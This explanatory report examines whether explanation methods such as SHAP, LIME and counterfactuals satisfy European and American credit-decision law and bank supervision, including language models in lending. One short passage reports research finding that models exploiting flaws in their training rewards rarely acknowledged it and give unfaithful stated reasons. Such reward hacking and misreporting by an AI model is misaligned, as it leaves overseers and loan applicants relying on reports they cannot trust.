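If evaluating each decision takes too much effort for the auditor, the lender can do most of the evaluations. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how a model's owner can prove a claim about an average, such as an error rate, to an auditor who rechecks far fewer cases. The owner evaluates on the order of $1/g^2$ cases and the auditor on the order of $1/g$, where $g$ is roughly the error the auditor will tolerate. For a tolerance of one percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 cases for the owner and 100 for the auditor, up to constant factors.

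One group may have a lower acceptance rate because it has more debt, so a gap in acceptance rates doesn't prove discrimination. The auditor can instead compare error rates, such as the share of people in each group who would have repaid but didn't get a loan. This is hard to measure in lending, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The auditor can compare default rates among accepted applicants, but these provide little direct evidence about the people the lender turned away. Error rates are easier to measure when a hospital predicts the risk of death, because it can usually find out what happened to its patients.

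Outcome tests also need enough people in each group. With only 50 applicants from each, the 95% interval for the same gap would run from about −9 to 29 percentage points, and the auditor couldn't tell a serious disparity from chance. Even a precise finding of equal error rates doesn't show whether the lender had a good reason for refusing a particular applicant's loan.

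## What laws and supervisors ask for, and what explanations give them

An outcome test can't show why a lender refused a particular loan, but European and American laws entitle applicants to reasons. The laws don't prescribe LIME, SHAP or any other method, so whether an explanation is good enough depends on what each law requires. Bank and insurance supervisors ask instead whether a firm understands and controls its models.

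### The European right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In the leading case on what this means, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A legal blog post, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), adds that CK's credit score was in fact good.

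CK asked the Austrian data protection authority for help. An adviser's opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union records that the authority granted her request and that Dun & Bradstreet challenged it. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), reports that an Austrian court found by final decision that the company had broken the GDPR by not giving CK the information, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. When CK tried to enforce that decision, the court handling the enforcement asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

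In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

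That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, and a lender can check such an explanation by rerunning its model. The lender with model $f$ could tell the applicant that it would have granted the loan if either the high debt or the missed payment had been absent. A SHAP report of 3/8 for each factor would not give the applicant this information, since the lender with model $h$ would send the same report and still refuse an applicant who had paid off the debt. A LIME surrogate fits the judgment's wording even less well, because it is by design a different procedure from the one the company applied.

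Even a perfectly faithful explanation of CK's score would have listed only the reasons it was good, and she still would not have known why she was refused a phone contract. The reason may have been the operator's cut-off, or an error somewhere between the score and the refusal. An explanation of a decision has to cover every step that led to it, including those that involve no machine learning.

Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025), a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't automatically exclude the customer's right whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judgment's subject headings include verifying the accuracy of the information, and confidential access to the material could help with that.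 But an official who receives only documents and can't run the model will often be unable to tell whether an explanation is true.

The dispute was about a missing explanation, so no judge had to decide whether a LIME or SHAP report was faithful. Challenging a report's faithfulness in court would be much harder, because the customer would need evidence about the model to show that the report was wrong.

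Article 15(1)(h) applies to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, those based solely on automated processing. A lender might try to avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on each refusal. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier judgment about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that makes this harder. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A decision could still fall outside the rule if an employee really weighs the file.

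### The AI Act's additional right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those remaining cases. If a decision relied on the output of a high-risk AI system and affects someone legally or in a similarly significant way, that person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR would normally come first for a fully automated refusal.

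*New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the European leasing association Leaseurope, confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply to them. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted in June 2026, moved the obligations for this type of high-risk system from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026 and that the amendments postpone only certain obligations and types of system.

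Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, separate from the requirements for high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it has probably applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the high-risk rules take effect, which would delay the right to 2 December 2027, but a careful lender would assume the earlier date.

An attribution could help explain "the main elements of the decision", but the system's role also depends on how people use its output. If loan officers overrule the model in 2% of cases, the applicant should know that the model more or less decides. The lender's records would include how often officers overrule the model, but a LIME or SHAP report does not.

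### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets out the details:

- The lender must name the principal reasons, and can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.
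- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered.
- If a scoring system made the decision, the lender can't leave out a principal reason because it would puzzle the applicant. The official example is "age of automobile".
- A lender that uses one of the official sample forms can't tick the closest reason on the list if the real one isn't there.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors that lowered an applicant's credit score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because an outside score may be only one part of the lender's decision.

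The circular's main point was that a lender can't use the complexity of its methods, or its own failure to understand them, as a defence. A lender that can't work out why its model refused somebody must not use that model for the decision. The circular's first endnote described post-hoc explanations, such as those from LIME and SHAP, as approximations and stated that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

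The endnote didn't specify how to validate an explanation. A lender that checked only how closely a surrogate's predictions matched its model's could approve an explanation that names factors the model never considered, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment showed. The regulation forbids giving such reasons.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), which addressed whether lenders that use AI may rely on the sample forms' checklist when its reasons don't fit. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

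The legal duty survived the withdrawal. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the statutes, the regulations and their official interpretations did not change, and nearly everything in the circular came from those. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) did not dispute the content of any of the documents it withdrew, but it removed the agency's explicit statement about post-hoc methods. A lender that sends out unvalidated SHAP reasons still risks breaking the law if they are wrong, but it probably has less reason to expect the agency to check.

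Validation still has support outside the agency too. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from a research organisation that studies financial technology, recommends that lenders validate particular explanation techniques in the contexts where they use them. This is better than approving SHAP or LIME in general, because a technique that is stable on one lender's data can be erratic on another's.

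American law requires less than the European judgment in one respect. The official interpretations of Regulation B state that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A lender can therefore lawfully give "level of debt" as a reason without saying how much debt would have been acceptable. The circular explains that one purpose of the notice is to help people improve their credit, but an applicant who owes £20,000 can't tell from that reason whether to repay £500 or £15,000.

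### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors also examine how banks manage the risk that a model is wrong. US guidance on this has recently become looser. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced new guidance in April from the OCC and two other federal agencies. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers boosted-tree credit models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are too new and fast-changing, so a language model that reads loan applications is outside its scope.

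The bulletin also rescinded older documents, including a 2021 handbook for examiners that dealt directly with explainability. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, banks were to determine under the handbook whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The new bulletin does not mention explainability, though it covers testing a model's conceptual soundness and analysing its outcomes.

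In November 2026 the OCC added a framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), says the OCC uses the term for AI in general, following a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions and lists explainability as one of about ten factors a bank could consider when rating an AI system's risk. It warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and notes that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. The framework sets no requirements of its own, but banks typically follow such nonbinding guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

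The nonprofit Better Markets criticised this framework three weeks later. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports its main complaint, that the framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Better Markets also called the framework inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster's summary partly supports this, since banks should not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, yet their boards "may establish" one. Better Markets' complaint that the framework omits the ultimate responsibility of boards seems only partly fair, because the summary does give boards a role, though an optional one.

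In a broader report, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. ECOA already guarantees a statement of reasons, so guaranteeing an explanation would add little unless the rule also set a standard for accuracy, and audits would add more.

### Safeguards for explanations that fall short

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, list five weaknesses of explanation techniques. Explanations may be inaccurate, may change drastically after a small change in the input, may not hold for a broader population, and may mislead while looking plausible. There is also no accepted way to measure whether they are correct. Evidence from theorems and experiments supports the list, but the last point is too sweeping. Although there is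 no agreed metric for whether 3/8 is the right attribution for high debt, the bank can run its model to get a definite answer on whether an income of £45,000 would have reversed the refusal.

They suggest requiring a suite of methods because one may not be informative enough. This makes sense if each method answers a different question, such as an anchor to show the rule behind a decision and a counterfactual to show what would change it. Having several methods vote on the right explanation makes much less sense, because LIME and SHAP can agree simply by sharing the same flaws. When methods disagree, a bank that has run five can pick the explanation it likes best.

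Their more interesting proposal is to allow some complex models that fall short of the explainability standard, provided they perform "unambiguously and significantly" better than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be small, and the bank would need compensating safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether outputs are stable and repeatable, some of them by third parties
- continuous monitoring of outputs, with better data governance and human oversight
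- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly when its performance fails.

For models that set a bank's required capital, they suggest stricter limits, such as allowing complex models only for certain types of exposure.

Most of these safeguards have the advantage of not depending on explanations. A circuit breaker, for example, works even if nobody understands the model. Human oversight looks weaker, because doctors in several studies found wrong advice more convincing when it came with an explanation.

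Models bought from other companies are a particular difficulty. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied them. Japan's supervisor accepts that validation may have to rest on the best available information, whereas the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it. A strict reading of the Emirati rule would exclude almost every commercial language model.

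A 2025 paper from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, as summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that insurers could deploy complex systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values and LIME and recognise the tools' limits. Where the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model instead. If they cannot reach the desired level of explainability, they should add other controls, such as human oversight, and document them.

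One of that paper's own examples shows how easily these limits are overlooked. In it, an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. Suppose that, ignoring their signs, the SHAP values are £120 for driving history, £90 for the vehicle, £60 for location and £30 for everything else, which gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total. If all four are positive, the customer pays £300 more than average, and if all four are negative, £300 less. Both customers would get the same explanation, and neither could tell from it whether their driving history had raised or lowered their premium.

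The table compares the main duties with what a local explanation can contribute.

| Rule | What it requires | What a local explanation can supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure actually applied, and which personal data the company used and how | A counterfactual that the company has tested on its model | Steps outside the model, such as another company's cut-off |
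| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The main factors behind the model's output | What staff did with the output |
| ECOA and Regulation B | Specific and accurate principal reasons | A short list of factors, if the lender has validated it | How much each factor would have to change |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | No enforceable standard; principles for validation and monitoring | Leads for validators to follow up | Evidence of how the model performs |

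### Can language models comply at all?

Guo and colleagues are much harsher in their position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They compared six regulatory frameworks with current explanation methods and concluded that the methods can't satisfy the rules for financial systems built on language models. They call the current situation "regulatory compliance theater" and want either fundamental advances in understanding language models or limits on where firms may use them.

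Part of their case is that exact SHAP would take too long to compute on text. It requires the model's expected output for every group of features, and in a text each word or word fragment is a feature. A 200-fragment application letter has $2^{200}$ groups, or about $1.6\times10^{60}$, too many for any computer to evaluate. But lenders don't use exact SHAP for large credit models either. They use estimates or group the features. A lender could treat each paragraph of the letter as one feature, so a letter with eight paragraphs would have only 256 groups. The explanation would be coarser, but perhaps still specific enough for a refusal letter.

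They also cite LIME's instability and the unfaithfulness of models' stated reasons, though their figure for how often models acknowledge cues comes from older models. They add that models which had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A lender shouldn't copy a language model's own explanation of a loan refusal into a letter without checking it.

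Their estimate of the scale of the problem is less convincing. They cite the 72% of UK financial firms that use AI and the more than $5 trillion that Americans owe in consumer credit, but neither figure measures how many credit decisions language models make. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe most uses of AI in finance as internal productivity tools and say firms are cautious about using it for critical decisions.

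The paper considers hybrid systems as a counterargument, and these seem to be the most practical solution. A language model could read the payslips and bank statements and fill in twenty fields, and a short scoring rule could then make the decision from those fields. The lender could get the principal reasons from the rule, and the applicant could check the fields. The language model might still misread a payslip, but someone could find that error by checking the payslip. Guo and colleagues therefore make a strong case against letting a language model decide on its own, which is stronger than their case against using language models in lending at all.

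### How useful explanations are for each task

#### Giving reasons

Local explanations come closest to being sufficient under the American rule, which requires only a short list of principal reasons. But the regulation doesn't define "principal". In Shanklin and colleagues' credit example, an applicant has four problems that add up to a score 9.5 above the reference applicant's, and which two count as the principal reasons depends on the definition.

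A lender can validate such a letter without settling which definition is right. Suppose it refuses anyone who scores more than 5 above the reference applicant. It can remove the named reasons from the file, run the model again, and see whether the refusal stands:

| Reasons in the letter | Score without them | Decision without them |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 4 | accept |
| High utilisation, delinquency | 2.5 | accept |
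| Short history, high utilisation | 5.5 | refuse |

The last letter fails the test because the lender would have refused this applicant anyway. The other two pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The test is modest, but unlike a surrogate's average fit, it concerns the actual decision. A lender with room for four reasons could avoid the choice by naming all four.

#### Offering recourse

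Counterfactuals are the natural method for this task. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from Singapore's regulators in which a bank tells a customer that it would have approved the mortgage if the average debt had been 15% lower. They suggest that laypeople may find such an explanation more useful than technical detail.

Even a true explanation may turn out to be bad advice. If the bank retrains its model during the year the customer spends reducing the debt, the new model may still reject them. The Court of Justice's suggestion concerns what would have happened with different data, and doesn't oblige a lender to accept the customer next time. A lender could fix this cheaply by promising to accept customers who make the suggested changes within, say, six months, unless something else in their file gets worse. It would then have a good reason to suggest only changes that it considers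 signs of lower risk.

#### Contesting an error

An applicant may object that the file contains a mistake, that the lender misapplied the score, or that the model's rule is unreasonable. Explanations help more with some of these objections than with others.

To find a mistake in their file, an applicant mostly needs to see the file. If the model uses 20 entries and one is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one, a letter listing two reasons will include it 10% of the time. An error large enough to cause a refusal would be listed more often, but the letter can also omit the entry whose correction would help most, as the missing utilisation entry in Shanklin and colleagues' example shows. A printout of all 20 recorded values would be a better basis for an objection than any attribution, and would cost the lender almost nothing. The GDPR is more useful here than Regulation B because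 the customer can find out which personal data the company used, not just the main reasons.

CK's case looks more like one of a misapplied score, where an explanation of the model doesn't help. She needed to compare her score with the operator's decision.

Objecting to the model itself is hardest. An applicant might argue that a model which penalises people for changing jobs is wrong about them. Incompatible models can fit the data equally well, so the lender may be right that its model is as accurate as any other, and the applicant may also be right that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. A faithful explanation helps by making this disagreement visible, but it can't settle it. Which reasons a lender may use is a question for law and policy.

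#### Detecting discrimination

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex, age and several other characteristics. The circular says Congress also expected the duty to give reasons to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain their decisions. This works for a loan officer who is tempted to refuse someone because of their religion, but less well when a lender's model has learned to use postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity, because the lender may not know the model is doing so.

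The legal test has also changed. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, reports that the regulation dropped its "effects test" on 21 July 2026. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it fell much more heavily on one group. In *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, another advocacy group and two companies challenge the rule that made this change. While the rule stands, an auditor who finds only a gap in acceptance rates has a weaker case under Regulation B than before, and needs evidence that the lender treated people differently because of a protected characteristic.

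SHAP attributes each decision to particular inputs, but those attributions may not supply this evidence. If a model doesn't take sex as an input, a marginal SHAP report could lead readers to clear it even though it relies on a substitute for sex, while a conditional report could lead them to suspect it even when there are good reasons to use an input correlated with sex.

Detecting discrimination also requires comparing how people are treated, and an explanation of a single decision covers only one person. "Short employment history" may be the true reason a lender refused a woman, even though it accepts men with equally short histories. The auditor would find this by submitting pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's sex, or by comparing decisions across many real files.

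#### Approving a model

A validator deciding whether to approve a model can use explanations to find possible faults, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". Explanations that reveal no faults are poor evidence that the model has none, because people often miss faults that were planted deliberately. Published interpretability scores are no better a basis for approval, since changing the weights or the comparison models can reverse their rankings.

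Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a more informative comparison, in which developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler challengers in a range of scenarios. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans a year of £10,000 each, and the complex model cuts the default rate from 3.0% to 2.8%. That avoids 20 defaults and saves at most £200,000. The bank and its supervisor can weigh this saving against the cost of validating explanations for every refusal and handling complaints when the explanations are wrong. The complex model would be worth it for some banks, but for many it probably would not be.

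They also note that risk-based supervisors tend to rate a model as riskier if nobody can explain it, and then apply the explainability requirements to it more strictly. The strictest requirements therefore fall on the models whose explanations are least reliable. An honest validator may have to conclude that a model is explainable only "to a certain extent", and ask whether that is enough for its intended use.

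### Explanations as one control among several

If regulators dropped explanations and looked only at outcomes, their rules would be easier to enforce but would not help an applicant whose utilisation the bank has recorded wrongly. Someone who accepts all these criticisms might still prefer that approach, and Guo and colleagues discuss it as one of the objections to their own position.

The better argument for keeping explanations is that different controls catch different mistakes. Monitoring can reveal a rise in defaults that no refusal letter would show, and a printout of the recorded data can reveal a typing error that would not show up in the averages that monitoring tracks. An odd reason in a letter can prompt a validator to run a test nobody had thought of.

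The controls may exist mainly on paper if a bank produces SHAP charts for its model and human sign-offs for its decisions but no one compares either with what the model does. It is then fair to call them "theater", and more explanation methods would only add paperwork.

A supervisor could guard against this with a test that doesn't depend on how the bank produced its explanations. It would draw 300 refusal letters at random, have the bank remove the stated reasons from each file under supervision, and count how many refusals still stand. If none do, the supervisor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the bank's letters would fail the same test. The supervisor would have to set the replacement values itself and make sure the bank ran the model it actually uses. Even then, a letter that passes could omit another important reason. But a bank whose refusals mostly stand without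 their stated reasons would struggle to argue that those reasons were the principal ones.
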